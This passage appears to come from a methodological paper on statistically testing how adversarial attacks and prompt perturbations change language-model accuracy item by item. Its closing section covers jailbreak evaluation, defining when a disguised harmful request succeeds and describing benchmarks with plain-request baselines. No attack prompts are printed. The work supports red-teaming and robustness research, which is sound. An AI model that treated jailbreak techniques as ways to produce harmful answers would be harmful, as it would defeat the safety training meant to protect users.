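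The calculation above uses the exact version of the test, which is rather conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the false alarm rates of several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. The rate for the simple approximation z = (b − c)/√(b + c) exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but only slightly. In the 200-item example, both alternatives give a p-value of about 0.011.

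The choice between the approximation and the exact test can matter even with many questions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two small models on 10,042 questions, and their accuracies differed by 0.46 points. The p-value was 0.049 with the approximation and 0.054 with the exact test, so a tester who chose between them after seeing the results could have reported the difference as either significant or not significant at the 0.05 level.

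When a paper reports b and c separately, readers can check the changes in each direction as well as the average. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models passages containing a false answer and compared two sets of instructions. One set told the model to check the passage but also to answer from it. Under those instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini switched to the false answer on 976 of 1,825 questions and switched away from it on six. The net change of 53 points alone would not have shown those six. Both conditions included the misleading passage, so this result compares two prompts under attack and does not test the hypothesis.

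In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) summarise the mismatches as a ratio, b/c, which is 3.4 in the 200-item example. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems with added demands, such as a required output format or a warning that the user's job was at risk. These demands often lowered the GPT-4o models' scores, but format requirements raised those of o3-mini, a reasoning model. A demand that seems to make the task harder can therefore raise average accuracy, though a format requirement is hardly an attack, and o3-mini had only one attempt per problem, at a temperature of 1.

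### A three-run test of the item-level claim

If q is at most p on every item, average success under attack can't exceed average success without an attack in any group of items, provided that the tester chooses the group without using the results being compared. The most informative group is the items that the model fails without an attack, because an attack could turn those failures into successes. A tester who uses a natural run to identify these items needs a second natural run for the comparison.

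The test therefore uses three independent runs per item, two in the natural condition and one in the adversarial condition. The tester keeps the items that the model failed in the first natural run and counts how many of them it solves under attack and how many on the clean re-run. Summing over all items, the expected counts are:

- Solved under attack after failing at first: Σ(1 − p)q
- Solved on the clean re-run after failing at first: Σ(1 − p)p
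- Difference: Σ(1 − p)(q − p)

If q is at most p on every item, no term in the last sum is positive, so on average the attack rescues no more items than the re-run does. If the attack rescues more items than the re-run by a margin that chance can't explain, q must exceed p on at least one item, and the item-level claim is false.

In the 200-item example, 36 items fail at first. About 5 of them (4.8) are expected to succeed under attack, and about 10 (9.6) are expected to succeed on a clean re-run. The item-level claim therefore holds, even though five items contradict the strict claim.

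Of the 164 items that the model solved at first, it failed about 17 under attack and 10 on the clean re-run, so the attack caused a net loss of about 7. Subtracting the re-run failures lowers the attack success rate from 10.4% to about 4.4%. The model solved 7.2 fewer of these items under attack than on the re-run, and 4.8 fewer of the items it had failed at first. Together these differences account for the whole accuracy gap of 12 items out of 200.

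To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester can apply McNemar's test to the items that failed at first, comparing the number solved only under attack with the number solved only on the re-run. In the example, the expected counts are about 2 and 7, respectively. The exact one-sided version is suitable because, if q is at most p, then q(1 − p) is at most p(1 − q), so an item solved in only one of the two runs has at most an even chance of having been solved under attack.

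The three-run test can detect a violation that the average does not show. For example, an attack might distract a model on easy items but help it on hard ones by making it reason for longer.

| Items | p | q | Fail first, then solved under attack | Fail first, then solved on re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 0.9 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 100 hard | 0.2 | 0.4 | 32 | 16 |
| All 200 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 38.5 | 25 |

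Accuracy falls by 2.5 points, as the claim about average accuracy predicts. But among items that failed at first, a typical result would be 26 solved only under attack and 13 solved only on the re-run. The one-sided p-value would be about 0.03, so the test would correctly reject the item-level claim.

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published precedent. It tested ten models on rating the sentiment of 200 film-review sentences on a five-point scale. Each prompt was run twice unchanged and once with the scale's numbering reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its rating 5% of the time on a repeat and 16.5% of the time with the reversed scale. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its rating 13% and 14.5% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. Six of the ten models changed their ratings significantly more often with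 the reversed scale than on a repeat.

They counted every change of rating, including those that weren't improvements, so their test shows that reversing the scale affects ratings but not whether it ever improves them. They also conclude that the other four models are biased, because all ten models changed some ratings at a temperature of 0. This assumes that outputs at that temperature are deterministic, but they often aren't for models accessed over the internet. They support their conclusion by noting that the Wilson interval for the share of changed ratings never included zero, but such an interval excludes zero whenever at least one rating changes.

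Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to know if a drug works better for some patients than for others. In a simple crossover trial, each patient takes drug A and then drug B, or the reverse. *Submitted for Your Consideration* describes a proposal to add a group that takes A twice to measure ordinary variation, much like a clean re-run. It also notes that the trial can't isolate individual effects because no patient takes both drugs repeatedly. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* addressed this by giving each patient four blood-pressure drugs and repeating two of them. *Response heterogeneity* explains that such trials are rare because they are long and expensive. The effects of one treatment may also carry over into the next. Testers of language models avoid both problems if they start each run in a new conversation.

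### What the three-run test can miss

Failing to refute the item-level claim doesn't prove it, because the attack can hide its benefits on some items by lowering success on others. Suppose that in the 200-item example, the attack raised the success probability from 0 to 0.8 on five of the 20 items that the model otherwise never solves. This would add four expected rescues under attack, for a total of 8.8. That is still below the 9.6 expected from the clean re-run, so the test would not detect the improvement on those five items.

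Medical statisticians call an effect that reverses direction between groups a qualitative interaction. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes two frequently used tests for it as biased and not very powerful. The three-run test also has little power when a model is accurate, because it depends on items the model fails without an attack. A model with 95% natural accuracy fails only about ten of 200 items. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the model would have to solve at least five of those ten only under attack and none only on the re-run.

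The number of items rescued by the re-run is random. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, found that repeating the same set-up changed the outcome of 12% to 14% of tasks in its three main tests, even at a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed. It warns that comparing an effect with one observed noise figure "compares a draw to a draw". The three-run test therefore needs a p-value, not just a comparison of two counts.

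The order of the runs also matters. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) points out that a period of poor service during one of two runs would look the same as a noisier model. In the three-run test, poor service during the clean re-run would reduce its rescues and make the attack seem helpful. Mixing the three kinds of run in random order spreads such problems evenly across them.

At a temperature of 0, p and q are usually close to 0 or 1, so the strict and item-level claims nearly coincide. Re-running the clean prompt then turns almost no failures into successes, and a few items that fail clean but succeed under attack may be enough to refute both claims. These successes may come from the change of wording rather than anything specific to the attack. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed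 the model's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing the question changed it 14.1% of the time. A fourth run with a harmless edit would show whether the attack turns more failures into successes than ordinary rewording does. This would help explain a violation of the item-level claim, but the violation would still count against the claim.

Finding the same robust-only successes when the whole experiment is repeated is not by itself valid evidence that the attack helps. In the 200-item example, the expected overlap between two experiments is 0.58 items (40 × 0.12²), compared with 0.12 if robust-only successes fell on items at random. The overlap is five times larger only because both experiments draw from the same 40 uncertain items. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of a training method, withdrew an earlier argument for this reason. It had treated the overlap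 between two sets of changed prompts as evidence of a real effect, although some prompts are more likely to change than others.

### Repeating runs to find individual items

A tester needs several runs of each item in both conditions to identify which items an attack helps. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a paper on updates to commercial models, cites a study in which single-run comparisons missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

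Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model solves an item ten times out of ten, its success probability could still be as low as 0.74, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. So even if it succeeds ten times in both conditions, the two probabilities could differ considerably in either direction. The difference between three successes in plain form and six under attack is not significant, since Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.18. With no successes in plain form and four under attack, the p-value would be 0.04.

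That would be enough for one item chosen in advance, but not for the most extreme of 200. A simple way to allow for 200 tests is to divide the 5% threshold by 200. An item would then need no successes in ten plain runs and at least nine in ten runs under attack.

Searching first and confirming afterwards is more efficient. The tester takes the few robust-only successes from the initial runs and runs each one 20 more times in each condition. Only the new runs count, since the old ones determined which items to test. With five candidates, the threshold is 1% per item, which 4 successes out of 20 in plain form and 13 under attack would meet. For the uncertain items in the example, the typical counts would be 12 in plain form and 6 under attack, so the apparent contradiction would disappear.

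Some tests don't need repeated runs. If a model must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter and no written reasoning, its probability for the correct letter is p, or q in the attacked version. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using these probabilities when available because they eliminate sampling noise. MedFuzz's permutation test could use them in the same way. Comparing p and q for each item is the most sensitive test of the item-level claim, but most developers of commercial models don't provide everything it requires, and it doesn't work for models that reason before answering.

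Miller advises against lowering the temperature in order to use fewer runs. In one of his examples, the probability of success on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce that variance.

### Many tests and related items

A tester who tries several attacks or models will sometimes get a significant result by luck. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their authority, runs 270 McNemar tests across ten models. If none of the conditions had any effect, a 5% threshold would produce up to 13 or 14 false alarms on average, though the exact test usually produces fewer.

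The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value. It divides by one less for each p-value after that and stops at the first result that fails. If the 200-item example had been one of ten attacks, Bonferroni would have required a p-value below 0.005, so its p-value of 0.017 would not have been significant. Kotawala calculates that allowing for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of items needed for each.

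Combining results from several models to get a larger sample doesn't avoid the problem. If ten models attempt the same 45 scenarios, a peculiar scenario may affect all ten, so treating the results as 450 independent pairs would make the p-value too small. *SudoBench* instead tests each model separately and counts how many show an effect.

Related items within a test cause similar trouble. Reading-comprehension tests often have many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller calculates a clustered standard error to allow for this. For each item i, let D_i be the natural result minus the attacked result, so that it is 1 for a natural-only success, −1 for a robust-only success and 0 otherwise. If D̄ is the average of these differences, the standard error of the gap is

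(1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ over items in the cluster of (D_i − D̄))²)

When differences within a cluster go in the same direction, they add up before being squared, which makes the standard error larger. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. In the 200-item example, the 6-point gap has an ordinary standard error of 2.3 points, and increasing that error by only a third would make the gap statistically insignificant.

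Clustering can also leave inconclusive a comparison that looks secure. Kotawala examined the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two adjacent models differed by 6.6 points, and by the standard calculation 432 questions would be enough to establish this difference. But the difference was concentrated in certain subjects, and allowing for that raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. With the same adjustment, the test was too small to separate six of the nine adjacent pairs, up from four.

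A tester who wants to generalise to new passages or subjects must allow for clusters of related items. If the tester only wants to know whether q exceeds p on some item in this test, these clusters are not a problem as long as every run is independent. The results are not independent if the tester asks a plain question once and reuses the answer in eight pairs, because one unlucky answer then counts as eight failures.

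### How many items a test needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap of a given size, δ, between two sets of results on the same items. Adapted to the two conditions, with K runs per item in each, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_N²/K + σ_A²/K) / δ²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The term ω² is the variance of p − q across items, σ_N² is the average of p(1 − p), and σ_A² is the average of q(1 − q). In the 200-item example, these are 0.0144, 0.048 and 0.042, and δ is 0.06. With one run per condition, the test needs about 228 items, so 200 is slightly too few.

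With ten runs per condition, about 51 items would be enough. But that design needs around 1,020 answers in total instead of 456, so if more items are available, adding them requires fewer answers than repeating runs. Bowyer and colleagues also advise against this kind of approximation for tests with as few as 51 items. In their simulations of paired comparisons, only Bayesian methods gave reliable intervals with few items.

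Pairing greatly reduces the number of items needed. Detecting the 6-point gap with different items in the plain and attacked conditions would take about 720 items per condition, three times as many as with pairs. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons between small models, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, and the factor was between 1.60 and 2.75 for half of the comparisons. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula already assumes pairs, so the saving is relative to tests that ignore the pairing. The saving should often be larger when one model faces two versions of the same item, because its two results will be more closely related than those of two different models.

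Some common calculators make it easy to get the number of items wrong. In an example where the right answer was 1,028, Kotawala got 515 from three of five tools by multiplying their result for two separate groups by 1 minus the correlation between the paired results. This shortcut leaves out the variance of one of the two groups.

These figures are for the average claim. The three-run test usually needs more items, since only the plain failures count. With the mixture of easy and hard items described earlier, a tester would need between 250 and 300 items for an 80% chance of refuting the item-level claim. For a model that rarely fails, the tester could need thousands, unless they choose harder items.

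### A procedure for testers

1. Before running anything, decide which of the three claims to test, how many attacks and models to include, and how to correct for multiple tests.
2. Choose one attacked version of each item and check that the right answer hasn't changed. If possible, prepare a harmless edit of similar length as well.
3. Run each item twice in plain form, once under attack and once with the harmless edit. Use the same settings throughout and put the runs in random order.
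4. Build the two-by-two table from the first natural run and the attacked run, and report all four counts. Give the direct measure with a Wilson interval. If there are no robust-only successes, report 3/n as the upper limit on their rate.
5. For the average claim, compare b with c using the mid-p version of McNemar's test, and report the gap in accuracy. If some items are related, use a clustered standard error.
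6. For the item-level claim, take the items that failed in the first natural run. Compare the number solved only under attack with the number solved only on the clean re-run, using the exact one-sided test. A significant excess under attack refutes the claim.
7. Among the items solved in the first natural run, subtract the failures on the clean re-run from the failures under attack to estimate the damage the attack caused.
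8. Read both responses for every robust-only success to rule out mistakes by the judge. Then run each remaining item at least 20 more times in each condition, and use only these new runs to decide whether the attack really helps on it.

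## What the gap says about why the model fails

A tester can also learn something about why the model fails by running every item, not just the robust-only successes, about 20 times in each condition. Most items will fit one of five patterns.

| Pattern | Plain runs | Attacked runs | Usual reason | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in both | Nearly all succeed | Nearly all succeed | The attack has no effect on this item | Success continues when the answer options change places |
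| Shared failure | Nearly all fail | Nearly all fail | Missing knowledge, a wrong answer key or a faulty judge | The same wrong answer in both conditions |
| Attack-specific weakness | Nearly all succeed | Nearly all fail | The attack misleads the model | Harmless edits of the same form don't cause the failure |
| Unstable in both | Mixed | Mixed | Chance | Clean re-runs change about as often |
| Helpful change | Nearly all fail | Nearly all succeed | A clearer format, a hint or longer reasoning | The gain recurs in new runs and disappears with one feature of the change |

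Even with 20 runs, some slightly unreliable items will look like ones the model always solves. If the model solves an item 90% of the time, it has a 39% chance of solving it in at least 19 of the 20 runs.

The 200-item example has 140 items solved in both conditions, 20 shared failures and 40 unstable items, which account for all the mismatches.

### Why a small gap is ambiguous

The three hypothetical models below each lose one percentage point under attack on 200 items.

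| Model | a | b | c | d | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 190 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 96.5% | 95.5% | 1.6% |
| Weak | 38 | 3 | 1 | 158 | 20.5% | 19.5% | 7.3% |
| Unsteady | 120 | 31 | 29 | 20 | 75.5% | 74.5% | 20.5% |

The weak model fails 158 items with or without the attack, which leaves few items that the attack could make it fail. The unsteady model's result changes on 60 items, but there are nearly as many gains as losses. A clean re-run would show whether chance alone could explain those 60 changes.

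Gains and losses cancel like this in practice. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise the instructions for smaller models and compared results item by item. On 49 questions about whether evidence counts as hearsay under US law, GPT-4o-mini gained 8 right answers and lost 9 with the revised instructions. Its total fell by only one, although more than a third of its results changed. The revisions were meant to help, so this isn't a test of an attack.

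Sampling cannot explain a similar result from *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a tool that makes small changes to prompts. When it swapped commonly confused words in a set of multiple-choice science questions, each model's average accuracy barely changed, but around fifty of its answers did. The test calculated how likely each option was and took the highest-scoring one, which involves no random draw. Many of the questions whose answers changed may still have had two nearly tied options, so that almost any edit could change the answer.

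*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results depend on wording by splitting their variance into variance between items and variance within items, much as Wang separated data noise from prediction noise. The variance within items comes from results that change when the wording does. It made up about half of the total for most of the models with downloadable weights and over 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares don't distinguish items that a new wording fixes from items that it breaks.

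They ran each version once, so the variance within items also includes chance, and they describe their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The 200-item example shows how loose such a bound can be. Each mismatched pair has a variance of 1/4, so the 22 mismatches give a variance within items of 22/200 × 1/4 = 0.0275, or 17% of the total variance of 0.166. If a clean re-run with the same wording replaced the attacked run, the expected share would still be 16%. Chance should matter much less for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at a temperature of 0.

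### Changes that cut both ways

An older study found a way to detect cancelling gains and losses without publishing the full table. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave seven models several versions of each question, with everyday changes such as typos, different capitalisation and paraphrases. They measured the change on each item as

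h = (2/π) × (arcsin √s_p − arcsin √s_o)

where s_o is the score on the original question (0 or 1) and s_p is the share of the altered versions that the model got right. The measure runs from −1 to 1. If the model solves the original and three-quarters of the altered versions, h is −1/3. If it fails the original and solves a quarter of the altered versions, h is +1/3. The average of these two items is zero, but their average size, ignoring the sign, is 1/3.

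For Llama 3 70B on a set of factual questions, accuracy fell from 37% to 33%. The average change per item was −0.04, and the average absolute change was 0.15. If G is the total size of the upward changes and L the total size of the downward ones, each divided by the number of items, then G − L = −0.04 and G + L = 0.15, so G is 0.055 and L is 0.095. More than a third of the total change was therefore towards right answers. Some improvement is expected, because an item that the model failed only because of unlucky wording can't score lower in its other versions.

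Evidence that a change raises average accuracy is much weaker. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to the end of 900 questions. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting to varying degrees. Five of the seven models did best with no added word. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1% with no added word and 59.9% with a polite one, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 11.1% with no added word and 11.8% with an obscene one, but neither gain was statistically significant.

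On school maths alone, polite words raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 2.7% to 4.8%, which was just significant at the 5% level. But with seven models, three sets of questions and five kinds of word, there were 105 comparisons. About five would be significant by chance even if the added words did nothing.

The paper does not count gains and losses separately, but its other statistics imply a lower limit on each. For Gemini with polite words, the average change in score was 0.009, and the effect size was 0.031. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across questions, so the standard deviation must be about 0.29 and the average squared change about 0.08. The score on a single question can change by at most 1, so the average size of the changes is also at least 0.08. Since the net gain is 0.9 percentage points, the gains must total at least 4.5 points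 and the losses at least 3.6. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the appendix says that Gemini ran with its default settings, although the main text gives a temperature of 0.

### Shared failure or chance

If the two results for each item in the 200-item example were unrelated, the expected number of joint failures would be 36 × 48/200, or about 9. The table has 31. It is tempting to conclude that some common cause, such as a gap in the model's knowledge, produced the other 22. But differences in difficulty are enough to create an excess. When the runs are independent, the expected share of joint failures is

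average of (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − N)(1 − R) + covariance of p and q

where N and R are the true natural and robust accuracies. The covariance is positive if the items that are hard in plain form also tend to be hard under attack.

Suppose a model solves half of the items 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, with or without the attack. It fails 40% of its runs, so if the two results for each item were unrelated, it would fail both runs on 16% of items. It actually fails both on 25%, even though luck in one run has no effect on the other. The hard items need not have anything in common, since one might require an obscure fact and another a long calculation. The model also solves each of them 30% of the time, so it doesn't consistently fail any of them.

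Repeated runs separate consistent failures from unlucky ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in template maths problems and found that most failures came from a few particular values. Taking more samples filtered out incidental errors and made this pattern clearer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that persist across paraphrases from answers that vary. Llama 3 8B's answers tended to vary on questions that needed clarification or had an unusual right answer, such as "I have no comment". Varying answers can therefore be a sign of a poor question as well as of the model's uncertainty.

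If a model gives the same wrong number to an open-ended maths problem in both conditions, it has probably made the same mistake twice. A repeated letter on a multiple-choice question is weaker evidence of this, because two random wrong guesses among four options will match a third of the time. If wrong answers split 70%, 20% and 10% between the three wrong options, they will match 54% of the time. The best baseline for the match rate is how often two failed clean runs of the same item give the same wrong answer.

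When a failure occurs both with and without the attack, it may still come from the model, the answer key or the judge. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the largest recent source of examples in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. In February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 five-option questions about the day's BBC news. The failures below are all on plain questions.

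- **Missing information.** A BBC Hindi article said that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. GPT-5 answered 10%, a figure close to those in English sources. Similar substitutions on Hindi questions recurred across all four companies' models, which suggests a shared weakness in searching for Hindi news.
- **A questionable answer key.** The BBC wrote that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 worked out an average of 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose five million, which the key marked as wrong.
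- **A mismatch between answer and score.** GPT-5 explained that an Indian intelligence agency belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but gave A as its final answer. The scoring program read only the letter.

Models from different companies could agree because they all found the same misleading source, or because they are all right and the key is wrong, so their agreement does not identify the cause. Putting the relevant fact or article into the prompt is a more direct test. If the model then succeeds in both conditions, it had lacked the information. Suzgun and colleagues found that models almost always extracted the right answer once they had the right source, and that search failures accounted for over 70% of all errors. If the model still fails, a person should read the response and check the key.

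Success on another wording is weaker evidence that the model has the knowledge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 models often answered at least one paraphrase of a question correctly, and suggests that they had the knowledge but retrieved it inconsistently. That may be right, but a model that guesses among four options has an 87% chance of at least one right answer in seven tries. A tester should see the model succeed repeatedly on the same paraphrase before ruling out missing knowledge.

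### When the attack is to blame

A natural-only success points to a weakness specific to the attack if the model reliably solves the plain version and harmlessly edited versions but reliably fails the attacked one. The wrong answer may also reflect the attack, as when DeepSeek R1 answered 175 after a question suggested that number.

Testing one rewrite of a question is often not enough to show what kind of weakness a model has. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), a Qwen model solved 399 questions in plain form and failed 93 of them under at least one of six rewrites. For 92 of those 93 questions, it solved at least one other rewrite, so rewording alone was not enough to make it fail. The paper then compared failed and successful rewrites of the same question, which controls for differences in difficulty between questions.

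The chatbot news study also contains the sharpest recent fall in accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues wrote roughly 100 adversarial questions in English, each with a false detail, and gave them to four models over four days. Grok 4 scored 96% on ordinary questions from the same days and 70% on the adversarial ones. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 46% on the adversarial questions. All four models date from 2025, so these scores may not apply to current models.

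These are not fair pairs, because the false detail changes the right answer. One ordinary news story was about the death of the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson, whose name at birth was Jesse Louis Burns. The adversarial question said instead that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died, and asked for the son's birth name. It also had a sixth option, "None of the above", which was the intended answer. GPT-5 replied that the son's birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. and chose the closest option, Jesse Louis Jackson. It failed to notice that the son was still alive, but noticing that is a different task from recalling the father's birth name.

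The added option may account for part of the fall. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of altered benchmark questions, found that replacing the right option with "None of these" lowered accuracy more than any other change it tested, on every model and benchmark. Those questions had no false premise. A tester could isolate the effect of the false detail by also removing the right option from the ordinary question and adding "None of the above" to both versions, so that they have the same options and right answer and differ only in the premise.

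Suzgun and colleagues report averages for the two sets rather than a result for each pair. Even if the questions were properly paired, we could learn little from the averages about whether the hypothesis holds for GPT-5, the model that fell furthest. Its averages were 88% and 19%, so its direct measure could be anywhere from 37% to 100%. Grok 4's would have to be at least 94%.

Their separate count of how often each model noticed the false detail is more informative about causes. Claude flagged it in 78% of the questions but answered only 46% correctly, so in at least 32% it noticed the false detail and still chose a wrong option. Grok flagged it in only 59% but answered 70% correctly, so at least 11% of its answers were right without any sign that it had noticed. GPT-5 missed the false detail in 64% of the questions. A better check of the premise might therefore help GPT-5 a lot, while Claude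 more often needed help choosing the right answer after noticing the false detail.

The test format can also contribute to the weakness. In their main experiment, Shimgekar and colleagues limited the models to one token per answer, and adding an obscene word lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 59.1% to 46.9%. When the model could answer freely, its score fell only from 79.4% to 77.5%. The added word was the same kind in both tests, so most of the drop depended on the one-token limit.

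The researchers also looked for the cause inside three small models. They labelled internal features "variant" if their activity differed most between prompts, and "core" if it differed least. On science questions, obscene words raised the activity of the variant features by 163% and their influence on the answer by 70%. The rise in activity is partly a result of the selection method, because the researchers chose these features for being changeable. The rise in influence is better evidence, but one of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, lost no accuracy with these words in the main experiment. Comparing items the model failed with items it still solved would show more clearly whether the features are related to failure.

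### When the change helps

If a model repeatedly fails an item in plain form but repeatedly solves it under attack, the item contradicts the hypothesis on either reading. Finding out what helped requires changing one feature of the prompt at a time. In an example close to this, Ackerman and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, and included a passage in the prompt that implied the right answer, no.

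| Form of the question | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Lower case, with a question mark (original) | Yes (wrong) |
| Capital first letter, with a question mark | Yes (wrong) |
| Capital first letter, no question mark | No (right) |
| All capitals, with a question mark | No (right) |

With a capital first letter, removing the question mark corrected the answer. But the model also answered correctly when the text was in all capitals and kept the question mark, so the question mark doesn't fully explain the error. Neither change makes the mathematics clearer. The model was probably almost evenly split between yes and no, so small changes in the text changed its answer.

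A clearer format is a more plausible reason for a lasting gain. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase questions in three ways. Averaged over six benchmarks, the worst kind of paraphrase did not lower Llama 3.1 8B's score, and the best kind raised it by about 3 points. They suggest that the paraphrases may have standardised the language, or that models may do better with text written by a model. A tester could tell these explanations apart by having a person rewrite the question in the same plain style. If the gain remains, the style is the more likely cause. To test the layout alone, the tester can keep the original words and copy only the line breaks, punctuation and order of the options.

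Checking for an accidental hint requires a different test, which keeps the form of the added text but changes its content. If the right answer is 174 and the attack suggests 175, the tester can change 175 to 300 and leave the rest unchanged. If the gain disappears, or the model starts to answer 300, the number was acting as a hint. If the gain remains, the added text may have prompted the model to check its work.

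A rewrite can also turn the item into an easier or different question that the judging model still rates as having the same meaning. In one of Tran's examples, the model gave this rating to a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Any apparent gain from such a rewrite would not count against the hypothesis.

The third likely reason for the gain is longer reasoning, since distracting text sometimes makes a model write much more. Response length is a useful first check, but hard items tend to produce long responses anyway. A better test is to ask for longer reasoning on the plain version. If the model then solves it about as often as the attacked version, the extra reasoning is enough to explain the gain. If longer reasoning is the cause, limiting responses on the attacked version to the usual length should also remove the gain, as long as the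 limit doesn't cut off the final answer.

There is some evidence that more reasoning can have this effect. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, it changed about 2.4 times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But reasoning helped little with typos, missing words and extra spaces, which lowered its score by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without.

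Many attacks change several features together, and these can interact. If an attack adds a sentence and changes the layout, the tester needs four versions of the item: the original, one with only the added sentence, one with only the new layout, and one with both. Suppose the model solves them in 2, 3, 15 and 14 of 20 runs. The new layout then explains the gain, and the sentence adds nothing. If the counts were 2, 3, 4 and 15, neither feature would be enough alone.

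Tran's tool suits this kind of test because it makes one change at a time and leaves the user to combine them. The order of the changes should stay fixed, since Romanou and colleagues found that the same two changes could do different amounts of damage depending on their order. Each version also needs new runs, separate from those used to select the item.

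## When success means a harmful answer

For a harmful request, such as one for help with identity theft, the model succeeds if it refuses or gives some other safe reply, and the attacker succeeds if it doesn't. Under the hypothesis, a model that responds safely to a request under attack also responds safely to the plain version. Equivalently, if the plain version gets a harmful answer, the attacked version does too. A request contradicts the hypothesis if only the plain version gets a harmful answer.

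| | Safe under attack | Harmful under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safe when asked plainly | a | b |
| Harmful when asked plainly | c (contradicts the hypothesis) | d |

Defining "success" as the attacker's success reverses the claim, which is an easy mistake to make. The claim would then be that every request that gets a harmful answer under attack also gets one without the attack. Any jailbreak (an attack meant to get past a model's safety training) that turns a refusal into a harmful answer disproves that version.

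Many attacks disguise the request, which can raise c because the model may misunderstand the disguised version or be more likely to refuse it than the original. If attacks only weakened refusals, c should be close to zero, since a model that answers the plain request has no refusal to weaken.

### Running the plain request

The attack success rate in safety tests is usually the share of all requests that obtain a harmful answer under attack, or (b + d)/n. It includes the d requests that also obtain one without an attack, and it does not measure c. To find c, a tester has to run the plain requests as well.

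*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that includes this baseline and uses the same automated judge for both conditions. Its main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack, or (b − c)/n in the table's terms. MLCommons, the industry group behind the benchmark, reports that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as on the baseline.

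This result fits the average version of the hypothesis, but a gap between averages doesn't reveal c. Testers using the benchmark are supposed to log every prompt and response, so they could count c by matching each attacked request with its plain version.

The baseline is useful only if the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 requests from the study of 17 attacks, where 31% to 52% of plain requests "succeeded", depending on the model. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, be borderline in seven, and clearly be allowed in two. If a model gives dating tips when asked plainly but refuses when the same question is disguised in a suspicious way, the result seems to contradict the hypothesis, although neither response is harmful.

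### Eight attacks on three models

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study from the University of Oldenburg, has a plain baseline and enough detail to show contradictions. The researchers put 50 harmful requests to three small models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, first plainly and then with each of eight attacks. They used three judges:

- **Keyword matching** counts a response as harmful if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
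- **A classifier**, trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, gives each response a risk score and counts anything above 0.5 as harmful.
- **A rubric**, applied by the larger model Qwen3-30B, asks whether the response refuses, and how specific and convincing it is.

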